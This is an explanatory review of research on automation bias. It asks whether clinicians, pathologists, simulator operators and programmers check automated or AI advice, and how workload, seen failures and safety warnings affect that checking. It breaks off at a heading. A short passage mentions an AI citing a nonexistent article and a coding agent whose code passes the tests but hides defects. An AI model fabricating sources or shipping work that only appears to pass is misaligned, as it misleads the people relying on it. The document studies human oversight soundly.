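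Nobody has shown that a habit formed with chatbots would carry over to a hospital. A student can look up a doubtful fact in seconds, but Pyae notes that in many decision-support settings people have no practical way to check independently before they must decide. Some research also defines reliance partly as not checking. Yan and colleagues asked physicians whether they would adopt an answer "without needing to extensively cross-reference literature", so a physician who thought well of the AI but always looked things up would have counted as less reliant. Their study therefore can't show whether trust reduces checking.

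Another problem with asking clinicians whether they check AI advice is that they may be checking it against evidence the AI chose. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians answered cases unaided, then saw a language model's answer and judged whether its cited sources supported it. When the physician had been right and the model was wrong, physicians kept their answer 92% of the time if they judged that no source supported the model, but only 35% of the time if they judged that at least one did. Physicians who already found the model's answer persuasive may have been more likely to see support in the sources, so the citations may not account for the whole difference. Still, a physician who reads the AI's references and then gives up a correct diagnosis could truthfully say in a survey that they had double-checked.

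## Prescribing with faulty alerts, and reading slides against the clock: the effect of workload

Clinicians who want to check a recommendation also need the time and attention to do so. Researchers often suggest that a heavy workload makes people rely on software, but they use "workload" for at least four different things. It can mean a harder case, with more drugs, diseases and test results to consider. It can also mean an interruption from a colleague halfway through the case, a deadline, or a second task to do at the same time, such as watching a monitor while writing a prescription.

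Different kinds of workload could affect checking differently. A harder case leaves more to check, an interruption may make a clinician lose their place, and a second task takes attention away throughout. A deadline limits the time for checking, however willing the clinician is to check. Researchers appear to have measured a fall in checking in a clinical task only for harder cases. The participants were medical students, and the fall was clear on only one of two measures.

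### Nine scenarios and an instruction to double-check

The 120 medical students who prescribed for simulated patients took part in a single experiment, which led to three papers. The first was *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017). The software used no machine learning. The researchers decided in advance which drug would trigger an alert, so they could control whether each alert was right or wrong.

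Each student worked through nine scenarios: three without alerts, three with correct alerts and three with wrong ones. Within each set, one scenario was short, one was short with an interruption, and one was long. A short scenario listed three drugs to prescribe and three facts about the patient, such as an allergy or a test result. A long one listed eight drugs and nine facts. When the alerts were wrong, the software flagged a safe drug and gave no alert for the dangerous one. A pharmacist rated prescribing the dangerous drug as a serious error in most scenarios and potentially lethal in one.

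The researchers described the alerts as highly accurate, but told students that they "should always double check" with the drug reference.

| Alerts | Scenarios in which students prescribed the dangerous drug | Scenarios in which students withheld a particular safe drug |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Correct alerts prevented most of the errors that students made without them, and in the 8% that remained, students had overridden a correct warning. With wrong alerts, students did much worse than with no alerts. The instruction to double-check came at the start of the same session, so they can hardly have forgotten it. Every student received it, so the experiment can't show whether it helped.

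### More work did not mean more errors

Compared with no alerts, wrong alerts raised the share of students who missed the dangerous drug by 33 percentage points in short scenarios, 25 in interrupted ones and 27 in long ones. If workload makes people rely more on software, the increase should have been larger in the long and interrupted scenarios. Lyell and colleagues concluded that neither complexity nor interruptions had affected automation bias.

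This result is a problem for the workload claim, because the experiment was large enough to detect a big effect. With wrong alerts, students missed the dangerous drug in 79% of short scenarios and 75% of long ones. The published counts and test result imply a 95% interval for the difference from about 13 points fewer errors in long scenarios to about 5 points more.

The researchers suspect that their long scenarios were not hard enough. Without alerts, students missed 46% of the dangerous drugs in short scenarios and 48% in long ones, so the extra material made little difference.

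The students also had no time limit, and spent a median of 2 minutes 45 seconds on a short scenario and 5 minutes 25 seconds on a long one. A junior doctor admitting patients overnight can't usually double the time spent on one patient without making another wait. The claim about busy clinicians is largely about being short of time, but the experiment gave students more work without limiting their time.

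Lyell and colleagues cite a similar result from a 2014 experiment in which Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt asked general practitioners what they would prescribe. Working unaided, the doctors were less accurate on harder cases, but difficulty did not affect how often they followed wrong advice.

The interruptions were mild. While a student was viewing drug information, a new task appeared on the screen that required the student to find and remember three facts to calculate a dose. The half-finished order was still there afterwards. When the alerts were wrong, students missed the dangerous drug in 79% of scenarios, whether or not they were interrupted. But the interruption came only after a student had begun to look something up. In the scenarios without alerts, 36 students never triggered it, and the researchers left them out of the comparison. The experiment therefore tested whether an interruption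 disrupts a check that has already begun. We still don't know whether frequent interruptions on a ward discourage people from starting one.

### What the students looked at

The 2019 paper, *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, examines checking itself, but only in the scenarios without interruptions. Students opened the reference page on the dangerous drug in 47% of scenarios when there were no alerts, and in 15% when the alerts were wrong. They were still checking, but the alerts had directed them to the wrong drug. They opened the page on the safe drug in 49% of the scenarios where the software flagged it.

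Scenario length had a much weaker effect on which pages they opened. Without alerts, 52% opened the page on the dangerous drug in short scenarios and 43% in long ones. With wrong alerts, the shares were 18% and 13%. Neither difference was statistically significant. With correct alerts, the share was slightly higher in long scenarios.

The average share of task time that students spent in the reference fell clearly, from 34% in short scenarios to 20% in long ones. But the long scenarios took about twice as long, so those percentages of the median task times come to roughly 55 seconds in a short scenario and 63 seconds in a long one. Students therefore probably spent about a minute checking regardless of workload, which is 18 seconds per drug when there were three drugs and 8 seconds when there were eight. This estimate is rough because it combines medians with averages, and the averages leave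 out scenarios in which a student opened nothing.

It seems more likely that students spread a fixed amount of checking time over more drugs than that they stopped checking because they were busy. Or they may have known that some of the extra drugs were safe and seen no need to look them up. The researchers suggest that students may have been managing the added workload.

Less checking explains only part of the harm done by wrong alerts. In these scenarios, wrong alerts raised the share of dangerous drugs that students missed from 47% to 77%. If students had opened the relevant page as often as they did without alerts, and it had helped them as much as it helped those who did open it, they would still have missed about 65%. On that estimate, opening the page less often accounts for about 12 of the 30 percentage points of increase.

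The rest of the increase occurred because students missed more errors with wrong alerts whether or not they opened the page. Misses rose from 35% to 46% among those who opened it and from 58% to 83% among those who did not. Students seem to have checked less from memory when software was supposed to be screening for errors. This way of dividing the increase is only approximate, since students chose whether to open the page.

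### Lower mental load among those who missed errors

In *The effect of cognitive load and task complexity on automation bias* (2018), Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera used the same experiment to test whether high cognitive load, the mental demand of a task, causes automation bias. Students found the long scenarios more demanding, but those who missed dangerous drugs had a significantly lower load than those who caught them, the opposite of what a simple workload theory predicts. There was no such difference for commission errors.

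The result doesn't show that a light workload causes errors, because cognitive load depends partly on what a task requires and partly on how hard the person works at it. A student who checks a reference against the patient's history will find a scenario more demanding than a student who prescribes whatever the software doesn't flag. In 2019, the researchers similarly suggested that students who missed errors had put less mental effort into the task.

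For the same reason, clinicians' reports that AI has made their work easier are not necessarily reassuring. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, a 2026 paper, describes an experiment by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked through difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. With the AI, they rated their mental burden lower and their confidence higher, even in cases where their answer had gone from correct to wrong. Their confidence rose without justification in about a third of cases.

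### Ten seconds to estimate a tumour

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested the effect of a deadline on 28 people who work in pathology. All but three were qualified pathologists, and 15 of the 28 had more than 15 years of experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images of tissue. Laboratories need this figure to know whether a sample contains enough tumour DNA for a genetic test. If the estimate is too high, the test may come back falsely negative.

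The participants first estimated 20 images unaided. Two weeks later, they estimated the same images again with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, they worked against a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The researchers had trained the AI, a working system that was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

The researchers used a threshold of 25% tumour cells, the proportion that direct DNA sequencing requires. They counted automation bias when someone's unaided estimate was on the correct side of the threshold but their second estimate followed the AI to the wrong side. This happened in 38 of 560 estimates, or about 7%. The rate was the same with and without the countdown, at 19 of 280 estimates in each condition.

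With so few cases, however, the true effect of the countdown could be an increase or decrease of about four percentage points, which is large compared with 7%. The 7% is also hard to interpret. It understates how often wrong advice misled people, because it is a share of all AI-assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right. But it may also include changes the AI didn't cause, since the same pathologist may give different estimates of one image two weeks apart. Without a second unaided round, the researchers couldn't tell how many of the 38 estimates would have crossed the threshold anyway.

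In another 29 cases, participants followed the AI's advice and moved from the wrong side of the threshold to the correct side. On this measure, the AI did slightly more harm than good, although it reduced the average error of their estimates.

When participants followed the AI to the wrong side, their estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. Rosbach and colleagues take this as a sign that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. But each group had only 19 estimates, and they varied widely, so the difference could well be due to chance.

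There is better evidence on how far participants moved towards the AI's figure. The researchers measured this as

R = |F − U| / (|F − U| + |F − A|)

where U is the unaided estimate, A is the AI's and F is the participant's final one. A score of 0 means that the participant kept the original estimate, and 1 means that they adopted the AI's. The average was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference but a small one. For someone who had estimated 20% unaided and then saw the AI suggest 60%, it is the difference between a final answer of 39% and one of 42%.

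Some of that increase may not reflect reliance on the AI. The formula counts movement in either direction, so a person who goes from 30% to 20% when the AI suggests 50% scores 0.25 despite moving away from its advice. Hurried estimates are probably more erratic, which would raise the score. In a separate statistical model that accounts for direction, the weight on the AI's figure rose similarly, from 0.41 to 0.48. This makes greater reliance more plausible, though erratic unaided estimates could inflate that weight too.

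Relying more on the AI under a deadline may also have been sensible. Without the AI, participants' average error was 15.3 points with the countdown and 13.6 without, so they had reason to trust their own hurried judgement less. The researchers report no measure of how closely participants examined the images, so we can't tell whether they checked less. Even if they did, that would not show they were less willing to check, because ten seconds limits how much anyone can.

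Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists usually feel time pressure from the number of cases waiting, not from a countdown on each one. A pathologist with a full tray of slides can still choose to spend longer on a doubtful one. Earlier research on deadlines gives little guidance, since some of the studies Rosbach and colleagues cite found that time pressure increased reliance on automation and others found a decrease.

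### A second task at the same time

None of the students or pathologists had to do anything else while making these decisions. This is a large gap in the clinical evidence, because competing tasks are central to the older research on complacency. Much of the research in this field comes from aviation and process control, including simulators in which operators do several jobs at once. Simple practice does not overcome complacency, according to Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010).

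In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, a 2017 review, Lyell and Coiera pointed out that some single tasks produce automation bias, although specialists commonly held that it occurs only when people have several tasks. They suggested that it may depend on verification complexity, meaning how hard it is to confirm that the automation is working correctly, and that this complexity adds up across simultaneous tasks.

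In an experiment by Bailey and Scerbo, which Lyell and colleagues cite, participants monitored either gauges with marked danger zones or a display of raw numbers whose critical values they had to remember. They did worse with the numbers. Checking a prescription is more like monitoring the raw numbers, since a doctor must compare each drug with the patient's other drugs, diseases and test results.

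Verification complexity could explain why students with one task and no deadline still missed three-quarters of the dangerous drugs when the alerts were wrong. It fits less well with the finding that students did no worse on the long scenarios than on the short ones. The researchers suggest that both may already have been complex enough to produce automation bias. If so, a study with much easier prescriptions might detect an effect of complexity that theirs could not.

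### Busy clinicians may trust the software less

Workload may also affect how much clinicians trust the software. Mertz, Toskovich and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration*, reviewed 40 studies, including a US survey of clinicians about a decision-support system. They summarise one of the survey's findings as "increasing cognitive workload decreases trust in AI". If that is right, a heavy workload would reduce checking by taking away time, but might also encourage it by making clinicians more suspicious of the software.

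The second effect is probably small. In the Romanian hospital survey, trust and reported checking had a correlation of −0.31. Suppose the correlation between workload and trust were equally strong and both relationships were causal. The effect of workload on checking through trust would then be about

(−0.31) × (−0.31) ≈ 0.10

This would offset the direct effect of lost time only if that effect were also weak.

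The survey's link between workload and distrust may come from the tools themselves, since a clumsy tool both adds to clinicians' work and gives them reason to doubt it. If so, a heavier workload would not make clinicians more sceptical of a good tool.

Distrust does not always lead to checking either. A busy clinician who doubts a recommendation can look at the evidence, but ignoring the recommendation is quicker.

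## Simulator operators before and after an automated aid fails

People in simulators usually do several jobs at once, so experiments with them can show how competing tasks affect checking. Researchers can also make an automated aid fail at a chosen moment and record what each person looks at afterwards. None of these experiments tested clinicians, and most of the aids were simple programs with scripted failures.

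### Watching gauges during a simulated flight

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people work on a computer flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand. An automated system detected and corrected most of the malfunctions in the aircraft's other equipment, and participants had to catch the ones it missed.

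*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an early version of the experiment, with 24 people, in more detail. Four gauges showed temperatures and pressures. In each ten-minute block there were 16 malfunctions, each of which moved a pointer away from its normal position. For half of the participants, the automation caught the same number of malfunctions in every block, 14 for some people and nine for others. For the other half, it alternated between 14 and nine from block to block.

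Before the operators started, the researchers told them all that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed. The researchers also told them to focus on steering and fuel.

The two groups did about equally well in the first ten minutes, but the group with alternating reliability did significantly better in every later block. After 40 minutes, these participants were catching more than 80% of the malfunctions that the automation missed, while the group with constant reliability continued to miss many of them. In the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the automation off. The group that had had constant reliability then improved but did not catch up.

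Participants whose automation had constant reliability did no better when it missed seven malfunctions per block than when it missed two. This is some evidence against the idea that people check less because they believe errors are rare, since an aid that misses seven malfunctions in ten minutes should soon look unreliable. But participants who weren't watching the gauges had little chance to notice the misses, because a green "OK" light stayed on during each one and the fault corrected itself within ten seconds if nobody responded. The subgroups were also very small.

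In the 1993 experiment, the difference between constant and variable reliability emerged after about 20 minutes. When participants' only task was to watch for malfunctions, they detected them very efficiently with either kind of automation. This supports the workload part of the claim better than the clinical experiments do, because it shows that people who were able to check often failed to do so when they had other work. However, if the researchers again told participants to focus on the other tasks, some of the neglect may have come from following instructions.

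### One wrong diagnosis at the start

*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) reports a Berlin experiment that tested whether people would check an aid more carefully after seeing it fail once. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes the same experiment more fully and reports an earlier one.

The participants were 88 engineering students who operated a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. When a part such as a valve or a sensor broke, an automated aid raised an alarm and proposed a diagnosis. If the operator confirmed the diagnosis, the aid carried out the repair. To check the diagnosis, the operator could click on tanks, flow meters and graphs, each of which displayed its readings for ten seconds. Meanwhile, operators had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an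 icon whenever it appeared.

All the operators knew how to check the aid's diagnoses, because they had spent about four hours learning to diagnose faults without it and had passed a test on another day. The researchers then told them that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should always check a diagnosis before confirming it.

For half of the students, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. It then gave either five correct diagnoses over about 30 minutes or 20 over about two hours, and then a final wrong one. The other students had the same sequences without the early failure. All the students expected to work for two and a half hours, so they couldn't guess which diagnosis would be the last.

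| First diagnosis wrong? | Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | Students who followed the final wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| No | 5 | 6 of 22 |
| Yes | 5 | 0 of 22 |
| No | 20 | 3 of 22 |
| Yes | 20 | 2 of 22 |

In total, nine of the 44 students without an early failure followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with two of the 44 who had seen one. The researchers used a chi-squared test, which is only approximate with such small numbers. An exact test asks how often a split at least this uneven would occur if the 11 errors had fallen at random among the 88 students. The probability is

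p = 2 × [C(44,0)·C(44,11) + C(44,1)·C(44,10) + C(44,2)·C(44,9)] / C(88,11) ≈ 0.049

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. This is just below the conventional threshold of 0.05. If one fewer student without an early failure had made the error, p would have been 0.09.

Nearly all of the difference comes from the students who worked for 30 minutes. After five correct diagnoses, students who had not seen an early failure made six errors, while those who had seen one made none (exact test, p = 0.02). After 20 correct diagnoses, the counts were three and two, which is no evidence of a difference. The benefit may have been wearing off by then, but with so few errors, chance could easily produce the same pattern. The error counts therefore can't establish that the benefit lasted for two hours.

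The records of which readings students opened provide better evidence. Among the 44 who worked for two hours, those who had seen an early failure opened 97.4% of the readings they needed to check the aid's correct diagnoses, compared with 92.0% for the others, so they skipped about a third as many. The difference was statistically significant and did not change significantly over the four half-hour blocks. Because the researchers assigned students to groups at random, this is good evidence that seeing the failure made them check more thoroughly. They did not take significantly longer to check.

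### Trust and checking after the failure

Manzey and colleagues proposed that two feedback loops determine how much operators check an automated aid. In one, a correct diagnosis raises the operator's trust, so the operator checks less. Because the aid is usually right, skipping a check usually does no harm, and the operator comes to see skipping checks as safe and skips more of them. In the other loop, a failure lowers trust and the operator checks more. They expected a failure to have a much stronger effect than a correct diagnosis.

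The first loop could run for a long time before anything interrupted it. Suppose an operator skips one check in ten, regardless of the case, and the aid is wrong once in 20 diagnoses. A skipped check will coincide with a wrong diagnosis about once in

1 / (0.1 × 0.05) = 200

diagnoses. Until then, the operator's experience suggests that the skipped checks were unnecessary.

The students' trust ratings fit the theory. Students who worked for two hours without an early failure trusted the aid more over the first three blocks, but their trust fell sharply after the wrong diagnosis at the end. When the aid failed at the start, trust fell at once and was still low after five correct diagnoses. It took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for one wrong one, and even then these students trusted the aid less than the other group.

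As the students' trust recovered after the early failure, the first loop should have reduced their checking, but they continued to open nearly all of the necessary readings. Checking also did not fall significantly among the students whose trust was rising because the aid had never failed. The researchers concluded that a failure has a more lasting effect on behaviour than on trust.

That seems right for these two hours, and it counts against the claim that higher trust means less checking. The experiment supports the second loop, in which a failure increases checking, but shows no sign of the first. Perhaps two hours is too short for the first loop to develop, or the students may have kept following the procedure whatever they thought of the aid, because they had just learned it and knew that researchers were recording their clicks.

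The earlier experiment, with 42 students using an aid and 14 working without one, did find that people cut back on checking. As the aid continued to give correct diagnoses, students opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential, though they still opened about 93.5% of the essential ones. That looks more like efficiency than complacency, since the readings they dropped were not needed to expose a wrong diagnosis. They were less thorough when a check was complicated, completing 97.6% of the necessary steps for the simplest faults and 91.1% for the most complex. The students whose aid did the most for them skipped the most steps on the complex faults.

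The simulator also gave feedback that clinicians often lack. If an operator followed a wrong diagnosis and ordered the wrong repair, the alarm stayed red, so the operator soon found out. A doctor who sends home a patient with a missed pneumothorax may never hear what happened. The error then cannot lower the doctor's trust in the software, and the doctor may even count the case as another success for it.

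### Opening the right readings without taking them in

Five of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to tell that the aid was wrong. The other six had skipped at least one.

As soon as each student made a decision, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked what the readings had shown. Four of these five students could not answer correctly. Three said the flow of nitrogen was normal when it was much lower than normal. A fourth could not recall how two readings compared, although the computer's log showed that he had opened both. The fifth knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, but could not clearly explain why. Of the 77 students who caught the error, only four failed to recall all the readings they had checked.

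Reichenbach and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing", meaning that the students kept clicking through the procedure but had stopped paying attention to what they found. Memory could also explain some of the answers. The aid's diagnosis implied a normal nitrogen flow, so students who had just accepted it may have reconstructed the reading from the diagnosis. Either way, the contradiction had not registered strongly enough to stop them.

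The earlier experiment had produced the same problem on a larger scale. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave its first wrong one, and 18 of the 42 students followed it, including 11 who had opened all the necessary readings. Thirteen of the 14 students working without an aid diagnosed the fault correctly, so it was not especially hard to identify.

Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, while those who missed it spent about the same time as usual. This suggests that many of those who missed the error never noticed anything odd. It doesn't show that haste caused the misses, because people who notice something odd will look at it for longer. In earlier blocks, when the aid was right, the two groups had spent about the same time per reading, so a supervisor could not have used reading time to predict who would miss the error.

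This is a problem for any hospital that wants to monitor checking through software logs. An audit of mouse clicks would have counted 11 of the 18 errors in the earlier experiment as properly checked.

### Being told that the aid can fail, and seeing it happen

Every student in the Berlin experiments had been warned that the aid could fail, so the difference between 97.4% and 92.0% is the effect of seeing a failure as well as being warned. The experiments had no unwarned group, so they can't show whether the warning itself helped. The warning may partly explain why even students who had never seen a failure opened 92% of the necessary readings.

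Two of the Berlin students, however, made the error even after seeing the aid fail. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, and the Berlin results are compatible with that if "prevent" means eliminate. But experiencing a failure did reduce the number of errors, and a hospital would presumably settle for a reduction.

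The laboratory had already tested, in an earlier experiment, whether trainees benefit from experiencing failures before they start work. Some trainees received wrong diagnoses from the aid during practice, while others were only told that it could fail. The first group later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not monitor the system more closely while the aid reported no fault.

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) analysed results from 23 students who trained with an automated aid in two groups. For one group, the aid failed to raise an alarm for two of the ten faults in training, and the experimenter told these students how many faults they had detected. The other group trained with an aid that worked perfectly. Both groups had been warned to check the aid. In the test that followed, the aid worked correctly for nine faults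 and then missed the tenth.

Of the students who had only been warned, 80% overlooked that fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed alarms in training. The effect is large, but the experiment was small, as the published percentages imply about eight students out of ten and two out of 11. While the aid was still working, the students who had experienced missed alarms also looked at more information during quiet periods, making 19 clicks a minute compared with 14. That difference did not shrink significantly as the test went on.

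The aid raised the alarm correctly for the next two faults, then missed another. This time, 22% of the students who had only been warned overlooked the fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures in training. A single missed alarm during the test seems to have helped the first group about as much as the failures in training had helped the second. The researchers infer that the improvement came from experiencing the failure itself.

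The missed alarms taught students to watch for problems that the aid did not report, but did not make them any more suspicious of what it did report. At the end of the test, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of students followed it, with almost no difference between the two groups. Both groups had been opening about 60% of the readings relevant to a diagnosis.

Checking only for a known fault saves work. Doctors who know that an X-ray tool misses small pneumothoraces should concentrate on the edges of the lung and need not repeat every measurement the tool makes. But a known fault may be a sign of unknown ones. A software update that caused the tool to miss pneumothoraces might also have made it worse at finding broken ribs, and doctors who checked only the edges of the lungs would not find out.

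These experiments do not show that hospital warnings are useless. The students heard only that the aid was imperfect, whereas a hospital's problem notification usually describes a particular fault, which gives clinicians something definite to look for. Seeing a failure also gives students information, in addition to making an impression on them. A student whose aid gets its first diagnosis wrong has good reason to think that errors are common, while "highly reliable but not perfect" could mean one error in ten or one in a thousand. To separate the effect of the information from the effect of seeing the failure, researchers would have to tell one group exactly how and how often the aid fails and let another group discover the same facts by using it, which the Berlin experiments did not do.

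### What two hours can show about fading

In the Berlin experiment, the researchers found no significant change over time in the extra checking that followed a failure. If that extra checking had halved every half-hour, the gap between the two groups in the last half-hour would have been only an eighth of the gap in the first. The researchers can't rule out a small decline, but a rapid one would be hard to reconcile with their data.

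An experiment of this size could not detect a slow loss of the extra checking. If the extra checking halved every three months, the average gap of 5.4 percentage points would shrink by less than a hundredth of a point in two hours. Manzey and colleagues point out that effects of this kind usually develop over months and years in real workplaces, while they had to simulate them in a few hours. To study changes over years, we need other evidence, such as prescribing records from the years after a drug safety warning.

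A two-hour laboratory session also leaves out most of what could weaken a warning's effect over time. The students had no nights or holidays in which to forget the failure, no new colleagues who hadn't heard of it, and no reason to assume that the manufacturer had since repaired the aid. They also received at most 20 correct diagnoses, whereas a radiologist might see that many correct readings in a morning. In some formal models, each correct output lowers the user's estimate of the error rate. If these models are right, the number of cases could matter more than the number of hours.

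### After a coding agent visibly fails

A recent study of AI agents gives some reason to think that renewed scrutiny can fade quickly. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 students and working professionals who regularly use generative AI, and asked each to recall accepting an AI's work without evaluating it carefully.

One participant found that an article cited by an AI did not exist. The participant said this "snapped me out of it" and was a reminder to put in more effort and verify things. Another described the opposite, having examined the system's work at first but stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job. These accounts resemble the two feedback loops that the Berlin researchers proposed. But the participants were recalling these experiences at the interviewers' request, and the interviews did not establish how long the renewed scrutiny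 lasted.

The researchers then tried to measure this in an experiment with 36 people who knew some Python. Each used an AI coding agent for six short programming tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote correct code for one task and code that visibly failed the provided tests for another. For the third, it wrote code that passed the tests but contained a hidden defect. Participants knew from the instructions that the tests covered only basic functionality.

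Participants found and fixed the hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases (50%) when it came immediately after the visible failure, but in only one of 11 (9%) when one correct task came between them. The researchers suggest that scrutiny revived by a failure may fade quickly, but they call the evidence suggestive, partly because the 9% figure comes from only six people.

Another reason for caution is that the fading effect of the failure cannot by itself explain the drop to 9%. Participants fixed the hidden defect 39% of the time when it came before the visible failure in a round, so their performance should have returned to about that level. The correct task may have lulled people into complacency. More likely, the low figure is partly due to chance or to differences between the participants, since one success in 11 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 41%. Some hidden defects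 were also much harder to find than others, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for this. Across all orders, participants did no better after a visible failure (40%) than before one.

Participants fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second. Between rounds, the researchers showed them how their first three solutions had performed, and some said this made them check more carefully. They may also have been getting used to the tasks. About 91% of cases in each round included some checking beyond the compulsory tests, so the improvement came more from better checks than from additional ones. Participants' confidence in their solutions to these tasks hardly changed, so, as in Berlin, behaviour and stated beliefs did not change together.

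In 35 of the 71 cases with a hidden defect in the coding experiment, participants generated evidence that could have revealed it, such as a test with the wrong result. In five of those 35 cases, they did not recognise what the evidence meant.

The apparent conflict with the Berlin results may arise because checking required different things in the two experiments. The spacecraft operators had learned which readings to open for each fault, and could follow the same procedure whether or not they felt suspicious. The programmers had to think of something the agent might have got wrong and invent a test for it. People may be able to keep following a routine through a long run of correct outputs even if they cannot keep inventing tests. If so, hospital staff would be more likely to continue checking if a notification told them exactly what to look at than if it told them to be careful, although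 neither experiment tested this.

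## Prescribers in the months and years after a drug safety warning

Medicines regulators often write to doctors about newly discovered risks. Each letter has a date, and prescription databases show what doctors prescribed for years afterwards. These records can therefore show how clinicians behave long after they are told of a problem, which two-hour experiments with simulator operators cannot.

However, a doctor can switch to another drug once, whereas checking recommendations takes effort in every new case. A change in prescribing could therefore last for years even if the same doctors would have given up checking within weeks. Prescribing less also isn't always better judgement. *Varenicline and Nicotine Replacement Use*, a study of the US veterans' health system, found that prescriptions for varenicline, which helps people stop smoking, fell after FDA warnings. The researchers think this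 may have harmed public health.

### Measuring a drop and a rebound

To estimate a warning's effect, researchers often use an interrupted time series. They fit a line to the prescribing record before the warning and another to the record after it, then compare the second line with where the first was heading. The usual equation is

Y = a + b·t + c·W + d·s

where Y is the number of prescriptions in month t, W is 0 before the warning and 1 after it, and s is the number of months since the warning (0 until then). The starting level is a, and b is the monthly trend before the warning. The immediate change is c, and d is the change in the monthly trend. The warning's effect after s months is c + d·s.

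Suppose doctors write 1,000 prescriptions a month for a drug, and the number grows by 10 a month. A warning arrives in month 24. Monthly prescriptions immediately drop by 300 (c = −300), but then grow by 30 a month instead of 10 (d = +20).

| Months since the warning | Expected without the warning | Actual | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,240 | 940 | −300 |
| 5 | 1,290 | 1,090 | −200 |
| 10 | 1,340 | 1,240 | −100 |
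| 15 | 1,390 | 1,390 | 0 |

The effect is gone when c + d·s = 0, which happens after

s = −c / d = 300 / 20 = 15 months

Prescriptions are back to 1,240 after ten months, but a third of the effect remains because they would have kept growing without the warning. If d were zero, the effect would be permanent, and if d were negative, it would increase over time.

The method assumes that the old trend would have continued, which nobody can observe. Straight lines also fit a fading effect badly. In this example, the equation predicts that prescriptions will exceed the old trend from month 16, but real prescriptions would more likely return to it. Comparing averages before and after a warning is worse, because it ignores the trend. In a 2012 review, Piening and Haaijer-Ruskamp found that almost half of the studies of drug warnings used inadequate before-and-after designs. Studies with a proper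 time series reported more mixed effects.

### Fentanyl in Valencia and Tenerife

In February 2018, the Spanish medicines agency wrote to doctors to remind them of the approved use of immediate-release fentanyl, an opioid far stronger than morphine, and to recommend alternatives. Spain had approved the drug only for sudden flares of pain in cancer patients who already took a long-acting opioid, but in 2016, 40% of first prescriptions in primary care were for patients whose pain was not due to cancer.

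García-Sempere, Hurtado and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Three Safety Interventions Targeting Off-Label Use of Immediate-Release Fentanyl*, tracked weekly prescriptions of the drug for non-cancer pain in the Valencia region, which has five million people. The region had already run two reviews of its own. In early 2016, pharmacists spent ten weeks contacting the doctors behind questionable prescriptions and discussing each case. They did so again for six weeks in late 2017, when doctors who wanted to continue a treatment also had to fill in extra forms and obtain the patient's consent.

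| Period | Weekly trend in prescriptions |
|---|---|
| Before the first review | +4.8 |
| After the first review began | −2.0 |
| After the second review began | −25.1 |
| After the national warning | +2.2 |

García-Sempere and colleagues think that the warning had no impact, although these figures, taken literally, mean that it turned a steep fall into a slight rise. They think prescribing was rebounding from the second review, which had ended 12 weeks before the warning. Their model allowed the trend to change on the date of the warning but not on the date the review ended, so any rebound that began between those dates would appear as an effect of the warning.

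The researchers say that prescribing fell faster only while the second review was running. The decline stopped, but much of the reduction remained. Their coefficients imply about 1,660 prescriptions a week when the second review began, 1,210 just before the warning and 1,330 nine months after it. Prescribing was then still about 210 a week below the trend from before the second review. If both trends had continued, the gap would have closed after about another year.

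The same warning reached doctors in the province of Santa Cruz de Tenerife, where people used about twice as much immediate-release fentanyl as the national average. *Changes in the consumption of immediate-release fentanyl between 2018 and 2022* (Pozuelo, Abdala-Kuri and colleagues, 2026) measured consumption from wholesalers' deliveries to pharmacies. Consumption was steady at about 0.82 standard daily doses per 1,000 inhabitants for the first 16 months. In April 2019, the regional health service changed its electronic prescribing system to make doctors link each new prescription to an approved use. Consumption then fell month after month, to about 0.62 in early 2021. In July 2021, the Spanish government began to require that new treatments be validated before pharmacies dispensed them, and by the end of 2022 consumption was about 0.30.

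Pozuelo and colleagues conclude that the 2018 warning had a limited effect. But their data begin in January 2018, only a month before the warning, so they couldn't compare consumption after it with an earlier trend. If consumption had been rising, flat consumption afterwards would mean the warning had stopped the rise. This is possible, because national consumption more than doubled between 2010 and 2016. But it was the same in 2018 as in 2016, so the growth may have ended before the warning.

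The later measures worked much better, at least across the province as a whole. But they are poor evidence about willingness, because a doctor who must enter an approved use before the system accepts a prescription doesn't need to remember a warning or care about it.

### Antibiotics in Germany

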